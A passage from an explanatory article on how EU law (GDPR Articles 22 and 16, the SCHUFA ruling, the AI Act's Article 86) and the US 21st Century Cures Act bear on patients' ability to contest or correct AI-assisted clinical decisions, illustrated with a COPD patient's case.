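Liu's proposal is untested, and it leaves open how to divide responsibility when a complaint reaches a doctor but the fault is in the model. It also relies on governance committees and monitoring staff, which many smaller and poorer hospitals lack. Liu suggests that manufacturers could take on more of the monitoring and that several hospitals could share a committee.

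### What the law provides

In the European Union, patients have a legal right to contest some automated decisions, but this right probably wouldn't help the man with COPD. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Under the first two, the person still has the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data must meet further conditions.

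The main obstacle is the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. As van Kolfschooten (2024) explains in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is meaningful. European data protection authorities say that the person must be competent to change the outcome. A doctor who considers the recommendation before prescribing the inhaler would normally meet that standard, but one who approves whatever appears on the screen might not.

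A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may widen the right under Article 22. The court held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that supplied scores to banks, and a poor score led the banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Clinicians don't usually follow advice so closely. Those in the intensive-care study fully matched the AI in about 42% of decisions, though the researchers had chosen cases where disagreement was likely. As things stand, a patient's claim under Article 22 is stronger if the doctor accepted the AI's recommendation with little scrutiny. Van Kolfschooten concludes that courts will probably have to consider each case separately, and argues for an interpretation that protects patients better.

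Patients may not know there is anything to contest, since it is unclear whether doctors have to tell them about every use of AI. Article 16 of the GDPR may be more useful for the wife's objection. It gives the man a right to have inaccurate data about him corrected and incomplete data completed, whether or not a doctor made the final decision. That could get the palpitations into his record, but it wouldn't require anyone to reconsider the inhaler.

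Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but van Kolfschooten notes that it excludes decisions made with AI medical devices. Even where the right applies, it doesn't entitle anyone to a different decision. The Act's duties for high-risk systems have also been delayed until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

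American law gives developers a reason to explain their software's recommendations, but only to professionals. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software can't analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must be for health care professionals, and it must let them independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. A graph of hand-written rules with links to the guideline seems well suited to this review requirement. It is less clear that a professional can review the basis for a score of 0.6 that a language model assigned.

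The exemption's wording doesn't cover software intended for patients or family carers. If the hospital gave the man and his wife their own version of the doctor's screen, the developer couldn't use the exemption for that version, even if it showed the same arguments.
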